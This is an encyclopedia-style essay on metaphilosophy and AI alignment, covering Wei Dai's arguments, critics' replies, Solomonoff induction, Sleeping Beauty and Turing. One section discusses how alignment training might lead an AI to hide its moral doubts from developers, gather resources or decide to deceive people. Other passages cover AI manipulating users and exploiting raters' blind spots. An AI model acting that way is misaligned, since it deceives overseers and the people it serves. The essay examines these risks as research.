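# Metaphilosophy as an unsolved technical problem for AI alignment

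## What metaphilosophy is, and what formal theories science and mathematics already have

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people ought to answer philosophical questions. Philosophers have long treated it as a branch of philosophy concerned with the discipline's aims, limits and methods. Since about 2010, a small number of people working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken it up as a technical problem. They expect advanced AI systems to face philosophical questions, and they want an account of how to answer them well that is exact enough for a machine to follow.

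### Confusing questions

Philosophy has no agreed definition, so this section uses a provisional one. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, meaning questions they have no established method for answering. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly gives "the study of confusing questions" as one possible definition.

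A question can be unanswered without being confusing. Nobody knows whether anything lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but we know roughly how to find out, by drilling through the ice and looking. The question of which beings matter morally is confusing because it is unclear what would settle it. Dai's examples of doubtful cases are insects and reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from rewards. Biologists can find out how a bee's nerves respond to injury, but no experiment addresses whether people owe the bee anything as a result.

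Probability supplies a second example when people can be copied. A laboratory puts a volunteer to sleep and tosses a fair coin. On heads it wakes her as usual; on tails it makes a perfect copy of her and wakes both women in identical rooms. Philosophers disagree about what probability a woman who has just woken should give to heads. Some answer one half, because the coin was fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Others answer one third, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. They disagree about what to count, not about the arithmetic, and the textbook rules of probability don't settle that disagreement.

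The third example concerns what makes a choice rational. A very reliable predictor has prepared two boxes, one open and one closed, and a chooser can take both or only the closed one. The open box holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if the predictor foresaw that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both brings a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Yet people who take only the closed box tend to get a million. Decision theorists have argued about this case since 1969 without agreeing on what would settle it.

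The definition is rough, and critics, including commenters on Dai's posts, doubt that "philosophy" names a single activity. The definition does at least pick out the cases that worry AI researchers.

### Competence, explicit theory and imitation

Dai distinguishes metaphilosophy, a field of study, from philosophical competence, the ability of a person or system to answer philosophical questions well. People can be competent at something before anyone has a theory of it. Euclid was proving theorems around 300 BC, but logicians did not write down exactly what a proof is until the late nineteenth century. Knowing the theory also doesn't guarantee much competence. A student who has memorised the rules of logic can check a proof line by line but may never find one of her own. Dai thinks a theory of philosophy would be the best way to make AI systems competent at it. This is a claim about research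 strategy, and it could be wrong even if both notions are clear.

Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) makes a related distinction between two ways of building a machine that does philosophy. In a "white-box" design, the builders understand philosophy well enough to specify it as an algorithm. Such a specification is an explicit theory, stated clearly enough for people to check and program. In a "black-box" design, the AI relies on the minds of human philosophers, and the builders never learn what those minds are doing. Dai's third option was to solve all the philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers, which requires foreseeing every problem the AI will ever meet. By 2019 he was also considering a machine-learning model trained to imitate what philosophers visibly say and write.

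Addition shows why the difference matters. A programmer who knows the rule for carrying digits can write an adding program and prove that it works for every pair of numbers. A neural network trained on a million sums may also add correctly, but the evidence for that is its test results, and checking those requires an independent way of adding. Philosophy has no independent way to check answers. Dai argues that unless people already understand the process that a model trained on philosophers copies, they have no good way of knowing that it would reach the same answers as the philosophers. He allows that a real design might mix the approaches.

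### Alignment

AI alignment, in the older and broader sense, is the problem of building AI systems that share human preferences and values. Intent alignment, the narrower property defined in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants.

Christiano, an alignment researcher, emphasized that an aligned AI is "trying" to do what its operator wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described the stereotypical misaligned system as one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

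An intent-aligned AI can therefore be bad at philosophy, much as a devoted assistant can give poor moral advice. Christiano's 2018 post allows that an aligned AI could make moral errors. He wanted a separate word for alignment partly to distinguish it from other problems, including "solving philosophy".

### Proof as a theory of mathematical reasoning

Mathematics has the clearest example of an explicit theory of a kind of reasoning. A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of starting statements (axioms) and a list of permitted steps. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a permitted step.

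Take arithmetic, and write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two axioms govern addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S(0) + S(0). The second axiom turns this into S(S(0) + 0). The first axiom turns the inner sum into S(0), which leaves S(S(0)), or 2. Every step matches symbols against a rule, which a computer can do. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether the proof is correct can go through it line by line until they find the step they disagree on.

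This is what Dai means when he writes that in mathematics a proof can settle any debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws, while in philosophy no fixed number of rounds may be enough. However, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Logic also doesn't determine how to find a proof or which axioms to adopt, but it does define what counts as success, which is much more than philosophy has.

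### Solomonoff induction as a theory of prediction

Empirical science works from observations, which never prove a general law. The closest thing to an explicit theory of this kind of reasoning is Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It represents observations as a string of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit.

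The hypotheses are all the computer programs that can be written in binary for some fixed machine. Each program prints a string, and the string is a prediction of what the observer will see. Before any data arrive, a program of length L gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each digit. Every extra digit halves the weight, so the rule favours simple hypotheses. No program the machine accepts is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. When a digit arrives, every program that fails to print it is eliminated. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the surviving weight on programs that print 1 next.

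Suppose the data so far are 010101010101 and two programs fit them. The shorter program prints "01" forever. The longer one prints "01" six times and then prints 1s forever. The longer program has to contain the number six and an instruction for what to do afterwards, so suppose it takes 17 bits and the shorter one takes 10. Their weights are then 2⁻¹⁷ and 2⁻¹⁰, which gives the shorter program 2⁷, or 128, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the rule would give a 0 next a probability of 128/129, about 99.2%. If a 1 appeared instead, the longer program would get all the weight, because the rule favors simpler programs only among those that fit the data.

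The rule is guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the world runs on the 10-digit program. Whenever the rule favours the wrong next digit, at least half of the remaining weight is on programs that predicted that digit or printed nothing, and all of them are eliminated. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight, which starts at 1 or less. The total can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰, because the true program always survives with that weight. So the rule will make at most ten such mistakes, however long it runs. If the world needs a thousand-digit program, the limit is a thousand.

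No computer can carry out the rule exactly. For example, a program could print 010101010101, then search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print a 1 if it finds one. Mathematicians do not know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this program ever prints another digit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer such questions for every program, and the exact weights depend on the answers. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have printed the right digits. The sum rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

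The rule has two further limits. First, program length depends on the choice of machine, and an unusual machine could reverse the order of the two programs above. Changing machines alters lengths by at most a fixed amount, so the effect fades as data accumulate, but with only twelve digits it could decide the result. Second, the hypotheses include only worlds that a program can produce. They exclude physical processes that no program could imitate, which a scientist can at least consider.

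### Philosophy has no counterpart

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, describes how he came to metaphilosophy. He recalls that at about twenty he thought Bayesian probability and the universal prior (Solomonoff's weighting) were an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. Puzzles about copying and forgetting then led him, at about twenty-five, to look for the source of probability in decision theory. Decision theory proved hard too, and since it seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, he began at about thirty-five to ask what they were doing.

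His path leads to the same gap as the three confusing questions. Solomonoff induction compares hypotheses by what they predict. "Insects matter morally" and "insects do not matter morally" predict the same observations, so no observation can distinguish them. Solomonoff induction also assumes a single stream of observations, and it does not determine how the volunteer in the laboratory should divide her confidence between two streams that look identical from the inside. It yields probabilities, which by themselves do not determine how many boxes to take.

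Proof helps somewhat more, because a philosophical argument can be valid. We can prove that if suffering matters wherever it occurs, and insects suffer, then the suffering of insects matters. But a person who finds that conclusion absurd can reject one of the premises, and logic has no rule for deciding whether to give up the premise or the sense of absurdity. Philosophers constantly make decisions of this kind, but nobody has written down how to make them well.

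Leibniz wanted such a rule in 1685, so that people in a dispute could one day say "Let us calculate, without further ado, to see who is right." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020), there are now separate computational approaches to particular questions in different areas, rather than the single method Leibniz hoped for.

No theory of philosophical reasoning is nearly as widely accepted as formal proof is in mathematics, or even as Solomonoff induction is as an ideal. When asked under his 2019 post what solving metaphilosophy would amount to, Dai said it would mean understanding philosophy "on par with" how well we currently understand doing mathematics or science, and preferably better. He added that our understanding of doing science is itself incomplete, since there is reason to think that no formal rule captures everything people mean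 by induction. In 2013 he had called the white-box approach perhaps the most promising, because few people had tried it and so nobody had strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. But he also saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin. Ten years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he reported that he was not making much progress on his own and that almost nobody else was working on it.

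## The argument that safe AI needs a theory of philosophical reasoning

The neglect of metaphilosophy matters more if AI cannot go well without it, as Dai (2019) suspects. He argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard.

At first Dai saw only the three ways to get the answers to philosophical questions that he had described in 2013, which were to program in the answers, program in a theory of philosophical reasoning, or rely on human philosophers. Other people later suggested two more. Humanity could agree to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, which advocates call a long reflection. Or developers could make AIs corrigible, so that they accept correction from their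 users and help them stay in control. Users who care about philosophy would then be safe and have a fair share of the universe while they worked out the answers. Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and the weaknesses of human judgement make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong.

A commenter called Shmi objected that claims of the form "there are only N ways" usually show a lack of imagination. Shmi compared this to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. By Shmi's account, Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of a mathematical flaw, yet it became the most precise theory in physics, even though it is still mathematically inconsistent. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others had thought of, and that a long search without an easy solution is some evidence that a problem is hard. Shmi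 agreed with that much.

A theory of philosophical reasoning is one of five routes on Dai's list. Anyone who wants to show that safe AI needs such a theory has to defend a longer argument:

1. Advanced AI, or people relying on it, will have to act on philosophical questions.
2. Wrong answers could be very costly and hard to undo.
3. Skill in science and engineering does not ensure skill in philosophy.
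4. Without an explicit theory, nobody could tell good machine philosophy from philosophy that merely persuades.

The first three premises support the claim that someone, human or machine, has to be good at philosophy, but only the last premise gives a reason to want a theory of philosophical reasoning.

### Whether AI will have to act on philosophical questions

An AI system can face a philosophical question even when nobody asks it one. For example, suppose an AI medical adviser has been instructed not to manipulate patients. It predicts that a patient will refuse an operation if it says that ten in a hundred people die, and accept if it says that ninety in a hundred survive. Both statements are true, and the adviser has to choose which to say first. Its developers cannot give it a rule for this choice because there is no settled account of what separates informing someone from manipulating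 them.

Joe Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also uses manipulation as its main example. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, is interested in philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. A highly capable AI will constantly face unfamiliar cases of manipulation, because it will predict and influence people far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can.

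One objection is that an intent-aligned AI would ask its users what they mean by "manipulation" or "good", and would avoid irreversible steps until they told it. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He wants developers to aim for AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, and he thinks nobody has to settle consciousness or metaethics (the study of what moral claims are about) first. It takes little philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. But he argues that asking fails when the case is too complicated for any human to follow, when there is no time, or when the wording of the question determines the answer, as it does with the adviser's patient.

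Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of the objection in the comments on Dai's post. If cautious overseers made clear that they worried about their values drifting, a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt them. It could even hold back risky questions until it had helped them work out which questions corrupt people. Dai replied that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. He also expected AI companies to compete for customers, many of whom would not care about philosophy. Shah hoped that the overseers would hold most of the power instead, but he agreed that such power could corrupt them. So an AI can probably leave most philosophical questions for later, but it cannot postpone the question of manipulation, which comes up whenever it explains something to a person.

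### How costly and permanent the mistakes could be

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust, and he thinks even "aligned" AIs could corrupt those values by accident. Suppose a man asks an AI to help him find out what he believes about justice. The AI tests thousands of arguments on a model of him and shows him the ones that move him most. Some move him because they are good and others because they exploit a weak spot in his thinking, and he cannot tell which. People could also use AI to corrupt one another's values on purpose. Shah saw that mainly as a problem of incentives, which policy might address, while Dai wanted technical defences as well.

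Countries can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Dai worries more about a future technology that lets people make their values permanent, which some might do to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. Carlsmith stresses that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, and he thinks a mistake threatens humanity's whole future only if it sets people more permanently on the wrong path. His examples are early decisions about settling space and about global governance once AI matches human abilities.

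A commenter named William_S asked how much philosophy a good future requires. A future in which our descendants live happy lives might need little, even if the best possible future needs a great deal. Dai granted a significant chance that people would "just get lucky", but did not think anyone trying to reduce the risk should count on it. For example, it may be impossible to influence universes larger or richer than ours, in which case people would lose nothing by never working out whether they should. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that the future is doomed without great progress. This weaker conclusion fits the evidence better, because Dai's scenarios describe how a permanent mistake could happen but give little idea of how likely it is.

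People could also postpone the irreversible decisions. Dai favours pausing AI development now, and he lists work on metaphilosophy among the uses for that time. But reflecting for thousands of years would require almost every government and company to hold back for that long. Some critics also distrust reflection, arguing that a man whose theory of society requires killing a class of people would do better to trust his gut.

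Uploads, computer simulations of particular human minds, could think faster than we do and would keep whatever humans do when they philosophise. They would also keep human weaknesses, and someone would have to choose whom to copy and what conditions to put them in. Dai has proposed a design that relies on idealised humans, but he says it may still involve hard philosophical problems. He also expects that if an AI switched to that design late, nobody would reverse the damage it had already done to people's values.

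Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai in 2026. They discussed whether a good future needs people to converge on philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. People with different moral views could each take a share of the universe's resources and trade with one another. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post had already pointed out that everyone might be horrified by what someone else does with their share. If one owner fills hers with digital minds that seem to be in pain, her neighbours have to decide whether those minds matter before they can decide whether to intervene. Good institutions would leave fewer philosophical questions for people to settle together, but people would still have to settle whether such minds matter.

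### Whether philosophical skill comes with general intelligence

Dai expects AI to lag in philosophy partly because philosophy has no equivalent of engineering's experiments and simulations, which let developers train a model hard on technical work and notice when it goes wrong. He also thinks developers will probably spend less on philosophical skill because buyers want it less than technical skill. Moorhouse and Dai discussed in the interview whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably fall dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

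*Can AI do philosophy?*, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, is more hopeful. He compares AI development with evolution. Natural selection never rewarded people for solving Newcomb's problem, but it made them generally clever, and clever people went on to do philosophy. He thinks they learned from it, for example, that logical positivism is false (roughly, the view that a claim is meaningless unless it is testable or true by definition). Developers, unlike evolution, can aim at philosophical skill directly.

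Bentham's Bulldog guesses that there is "maybe" a 60% chance that people could, in principle and with whatever effort it takes, create AIs able to answer the big moral questions correctly. He thinks superintelligence might or might not bring great philosophical ability by default.

One reason to expect AI to become good at philosophy by default is that clear concepts are useful. An AI that confuses correlation with cause will design bad experiments, so training it in science should sharpen its thinking in general. This works for concepts that experience can test. But an AI that thinks insects matter morally and an AI that thinks they don't can build equally good bridges, so training AI to build bridges will not favour either view. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a thinker with the wrong starting points could remain wrong.

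Shah expected AIs to have roughly the human mix of abilities, because he thought developers would produce them by a process similar to the one that produced humans. He added that the internet holds plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. Dai agreed that this could happen, since humans developed philosophical ability for some reason nobody understands and AIs might develop it for the same reason. But he called this risky to rely on, and Shah agreed that the risk was a strong argument for Dai's position.

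Carlsmith separates being able to do philosophy from being disposed to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably have the ability, since a superintelligence would know better than we do how humans extend their concepts. He is more worried about whether they would use that knowledge. He wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it correct philosophy because he suspects that some questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct method. Two ways of extending our moral practices might lead to different conclusions about medical experiments on pigs without either being mistaken. People could still care a great deal that AIs extend those practices in our way, even though we can't say exactly what our way is. Teaching philosophy to an AI would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.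 If this is right, we can't leave philosophy to a superintelligence on the assumption that all good reasoners reach the same conclusions.

One of Dai's complaints in the comments on Carlsmith's essay was that people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise, and he found none of these acceptable. The essay itself raises the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow, which Carlsmith compares to the question of whom an AI should be aligned to. He takes no strong stand on either.

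Dai also warned that an AI might seem philosophically competent but lack important parts of human philosophy. If AIs overtook people at most things but lagged in philosophy, he thought it would be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way out, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies. He expects AIs to lack this insight by default, although that may be easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

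### Telling good philosophy from persuasive philosophy

Developers often train language models by having people compare two answers, then making the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. Suppose a model writes two answers about whether insects matter morally. One is sound but hesitant. The other is fluent, but it uses "suffer" first to mean reacting to injury and later to mean feeling pain. A rater who misses the switch may well prefer the fluent answer, and the model will then make such switches more often. Someone can run a computer program to find a bug, but in philosophy the rater's opinion is often the last check. More powerful training will exploit more of the raters' blind spots, and Dai told Carlsmith that human evaluations do not seem safe under superhuman optimisation.

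Some critics reply that this is a general problem with training on human judgement, which also affects economic plans that look good and turn out badly, and they would rather work on that. They also expect people to notice when machine philosophers are incompetent and to refuse them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But proofs are easier to check than philosophical arguments. Dai fears that AIs will seem to improve at philosophy more than they do, and that people who distrust them today will stop distrusting them.

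Bentham's Bulldog offers a way to build trust gradually. Good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Readers of Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, can see how good he is without being able to work at his level. So human philosophers could grade AIs that are somewhat better than themselves, judging the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agree with the answer. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. But errors could build up. If each round had a one-in-ten chance of rewarding a flaw that later graders inherit, ten rounds would have only about a 35% chance of avoiding all such flaws. On another Forethought episode, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The episode also covered the danger that selecting against moral conclusions that look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

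Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules, for example about how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. Developers would see which AIs do best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then trust those AIs on philosophy. This would probably expose general bad habits such as overconfidence. But two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about how far to trust the intuition that torture is always wrong, because no forecast depends on that intuition.

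Carlsmith would use the same basic methods he recommends for other research that is hard to check. They include examples of people doing philosophy well in real situations, expert graders, experiments on how models generalize, and tools for inspecting models' reasoning. He concedes that ethics never provides the feedback that forecasters get when they learn whether their predictions came true. He would therefore start with AIs that are safe enough for less delicate work and use them to study the delicate cases. He admits that manipulation undermines this plan, because those first AIs could already be manipulating the people who work with them.

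Shah had similarly suggested to Dai that people and a corrigible AI could solve metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI would probably be little help unless humans had already made much progress. Shah thought this conflated two claims. If the trouble is that metaphilosophy is very hard, that is equally true whether or not people start now. If the trouble is only that people have not tried, an AI could still help once they told it they cared about the answer. Dai later gave a better reply, asking how anyone would know, without a solution to metaphilosophy, whether the AI was helping or pushing them "off the rails".

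The premise that nobody could tell the difference is too strong as a universal claim. People with no theory of philosophy can spot contradictions, factual errors and words that change meaning partway through an argument. Mathematicians judged proofs for over two thousand years before anyone defined a proof exactly. People's unaided judgement is least reliable where an AI is much better at arguing than they are at checking, and a theory would help most there. People would have to judge the theory by the same fallible means, but they could examine one fixed text for years, whereas an AI can produce new arguments faster than anyone can read them.

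### Whether alignment training suppresses philosophical doubt

In December 2025 Dai argued that making an AI aligned could make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are, so he thinks a competent thinker, human or AI, should be uncertain about it. Some positions such a thinker should take seriously conflict with complete loyalty to humans. If there are objective moral facts, an AI should perhaps follow them when humans want something else. If anyone's real values are the ones they would hold after full reflection, an AI's may differ from every human's. An AI that gives these positions even a 10% chance cannot be certain that it ought to do what people want.

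Training that rewards this certainty would therefore discourage the reasoning that leads to doubt. Dai thought an AI might respond by adopting strong moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts. It might instead profess uncertainty without ever applying it to its own values, or recognize that it should be uncertain and hide this from its developers.

The doubts could also affect how the AI behaves. Dai thinks a competent agent that is unsure about morality should gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until it knows more. Developers have good reason to train that tendency out, since an AI that gathers resources for its own purposes is one of the things they fear most. Carlsmith gives a simpler case, in which an AI committed to honesty reflects further, decides that other things outweigh honesty, and starts deceiving people.

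Dai's argument is conceptual, without experimental evidence, and he said he was still uncertain how much it should change his own hopes. It also assumes that alignment requires certainty. A nurse can follow her hospital's rules faithfully while doubting the moral theory behind them, and developers could reward an AI for admitting similar doubts. This approach addresses the worry about suppressed reasoning better than the worry about behaviour, because the hospital's rules are useful only if the nurse's doubts rarely lead her to break them.

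Another reply is that the work could be divided among different systems. Some could do philosophical research without treating the conclusions as their own reasons for acting. Others could use that research to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and the rest could be tools that follow instructions and do no philosophy. The person who suggested this was not sure that it would remove the conflict. It would at least keep an AI's doubts about morality from directly changing what it does, but people would still have to judge the research systems' conclusions before anyone acted on them.

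## Philosophy as the search for which computation to run

People could more easily judge philosophy done by machines, and by one another, if they could say what task a philosopher is carrying out. One proposal is that a person is philosophically confused when she doesn't know which computation would answer her question, and that philosophy is the search for that computation. Once she has found it, a machine can do the calculation that remains.

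The proposal has no standard statement. It is a reading of two published ideas, and their authors might not accept it. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* presents Dai's idea that confusing questions lack an established method for answering them. If such a method has to be exact enough for a machine to follow, then someone who lacks a method lacks a computation. The second idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "executable philosophy", which requires the terms of a philosophical analysis to be useful for writing programs. He describes it in *Executable philosophy*, an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to found.

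The entry illustrates the requirement with chess. A twenty-page paper might define a good move as one that is better than the alternatives, but a programmer who reads it is no closer to a chess program, because she can't compute "better" either. A definition that works backwards from checkmate would help her. A position with White to move is won for White if White can give checkmate at once, or can make a move after which Black has legal replies and every reply leads to a position won for White. No computer is fast enough to apply this rule from the opening position, but every step of the rule is computable. Yudkowsky treats ethics the same way and would replace the question "What is goodness made out of?" with "What algorithm would compute goodness?"

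### The four parts of the proposal

Stated exactly, the proposal has four parts:

- a question in ordinary words;
- a set of candidate computations, each of which takes a description of the situation and returns an answer;
- a standard for preferring one candidate to another;
- a search, which turns up candidates and applies the standard to them.

A person is confused about the question if she has no standard for judging candidates, or has one but cannot defend any candidate by it. Ordinary ignorance is different. Nobody knows the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi, but programmers know how to compute it and lack only the time.

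A commenter on Dai's post proposed a rival account of confusion. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row and then lands tails. An observer who had been almost certain that it always lands heads now has to spread her confidence over many hypotheses. The commenter thought that confusion is this spreading of confidence, and that the feeling is useful because it prompts people to explore. But the observer still knows which computation to run, since the rules of probability determine how she should revise her beliefs. On the search view, she is therefore surprised but not yet philosophically confused.

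The search view also explains why philosophy seems to settle so little. Once people agree on which computation to run for a question, they hand the question to whoever is best at running that computation, and philosophers keep the questions for which the search has failed so far. Physics was once called "natural philosophy", and economics grew out of moral philosophy. One remark in the discussion of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, an earlier post by Dai, is that a question stops being philosophy when it stops being confusing.

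### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a better-known version of the case of the volunteer copied in her sleep, with a drug in place of the copying machine. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, and every awakening feels the same to her. Each time she wakes, the researchers ask what probability she gives to heads.

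Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times and the coin lands heads 500 times. Each heads run has one awakening and each tails run has two, which makes 1,500 awakenings. A program that counts runs divides 500 by 1,000 and returns 1/2. A program that counts awakenings divides 500 by 1,500 and returns 1/3. Either program takes a few lines. Both sides accept these numbers and, as with the copied volunteer, disagree only about what to count.

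A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* saw nothing mysterious in where probability comes from, because people can repeat an experiment and count how often an event happens. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, though, someone must decide before counting whether one repetition is a run of the experiment or an awakening.

Betting supports either answer, depending on whether the researchers honour one ticket or two after tails. Suppose that at each awakening they sell her a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Over 1,000 runs she buys 1,500 tickets and 500 of them pay, so she breaks even at about 33 cents, which fits 1/3. If the researchers cancel every ticket she buys on a Tuesday, she holds 1,000 valid tickets and 500 of them pay, so she breaks even at 50 cents, which fits 1/2.

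Other standards conflict with one another. It seems reasonable that she shouldn't change her mind without learning anything. She gave heads 1/2 on Sunday and knew for certain that she would wake, which favours 1/2. But the researchers wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands, so suppose they toss it on Monday night, after telling her what day it is. She should surely give 1/2 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Yet if she gave heads 1/2 before they told her, and split the other half evenly between Monday and Tuesday after tails, then ruling out Tuesday raises her probability for heads to 2/3. Anyone who answers 1/2 has to accept that result or have her revise her beliefs in an unusual way, and anyone who answers 1/3 has to explain why waking taught her something.

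Perhaps there are two questions, one about runs and one about awakenings, each with its own correct program. If so, the search would have succeeded by showing that the original question was ambiguous. A commenter suggested something similar about Newcomb's problem, the choice between one box and two. This answer satisfies people who only want to know how to bet, since the terms of the bet determine what to count, but not people who think Sleeping Beauty must have some degree of confidence in heads when she wakes, whether or not anyone offers her a bet.

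### Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure

The search has gone much better elsewhere. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians could recognise a mechanical procedure, such as long division, but had no definition of one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement in a basic logical language is valid. Someone who found such a procedure could present it without a general definition, but proving that none exists requires knowing what counts as a procedure.

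Alan Turing defined computation in 1936 by considering a clerk who calculates on squared paper. The clerk can tell apart only a limited number of symbols, see only a few squares at once, and be in only a limited number of states of mind. In one step the clerk changes a symbol, looks at a nearby square or enters another state of mind. Turing then described a machine that works the same way, reading one square of a paper tape at a time and following a finite table. Each line of the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a table that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two lines. If the square has a stroke, the machine leaves it and moves right. If the square is blank, the machine writes a stroke and stops.

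All four parts of the proposal appear in this case. The question was what a mechanical procedure is. The logician Alonzo Church had already offered a candidate, based on a notation for functions. The standard was that a definition should cover everything people recognise as mechanical and nothing else, and preferably show why. Kurt Gödel had doubted Church's definition but found Turing's convincing, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. Nobody can prove that either matches the informal idea, because that idea isn't exact enough to appear in a proof. Mathematicians accept the match because Turing's analysis of the clerk is persuasive and because very different definitions agree.

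The case doesn't fit the proposal perfectly. Turing found a definition of computation rather than a program that answers the question "What is a mechanical procedure?" He then used the definition to show that no mechanical procedure does what Hilbert and Ackermann wanted. So the proposal has to count a proof that no computation exists as a successful search. Mathematicians also agreed about nearly every example of a mechanical procedure before Turing defined one, an advantage that students of Sleeping Beauty lack.

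### Questions that resist the search

For some questions, such as why anything exists, it is hard even to think of a candidate computation. A program could trace an event back through its causes, but it would either run forever or stop at something without a cause, and in neither case would it explain why there is a chain of causes at all. Another program could go through every mathematical structure and print "exists" for each, in line with the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them exist. No observation could favour that program over one that prints "exists" only for our universe, because an observer would find herself in an existing world either way.

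A note at the end of the Arbital entry suggests this question as an exercise, with Tegmark's hypothesis as an answer to consider but not accept. The note then replaces it with the question of why some things exist more than others, which at least has candidate answers. For example, a program could weight possible worlds by simplicity, as Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses. But weighting worlds presupposes that there are worlds to weight, so it doesn't answer the original question.

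Yudkowsky also deals with such questions by asking what process in the mind produces the confusion. This question must have an answer, because people really are confused and something in their brains makes them so. For free will, he wants a step-by-step account of the mental process that makes free will seem to conflict with determinism. He does not accept "people evolved to feel free because it was socially useful", since that gives a cause for the feeling without describing how it works. He considers the question resolved when it no longer feels confusing, and he suggests checking whether one could now write a program that would be confused in the same way.

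If we apply this method to the question of why anything exists, we might find that people look for the cause of every object because the habit serves them well, and then apply the habit to the whole of reality. Some people would then stop being puzzled, but others could accept this explanation and still want to know why there is something. The method guarantees an answer to the question about the mind, but it guarantees one to the original question only if that question was a by-product of the mind's habits. A commenter on the entry also objected that it isn't clear how anyone would turn "Are there unverifiable truths?" into a question about designing an AI.

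Questions about what a person ought to want have the opposite problem, because too many programs could answer them. Suppose a man would rather restore an old boat than visit his ageing father. One program predicts what he would want after ten more years of reflection. Another finds the choice that would leave him most satisfied, and a third finds the choice most of his neighbours would approve of. He could run all three, trust every output and still not know which one he should follow. If he chooses the program that best serves his goals, he has already used what he wants to decide what he ought to want.

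### Whether the search needs another search

These cases lead to the main objection, which is that the standard for choosing a computation is itself a matter of philosophy. Philosophers have no agreed method for deciding between "do not change your mind without evidence" and "give 1/2 to a fair coin that nobody has tossed". So the question of which standard to use is confusing in exactly the sense that the proposal defines. Settling it requires a set of candidate standards and a further standard for comparing them. The same question then arises about that further standard, so if every standard must first be chosen by such a search, no search can begin.

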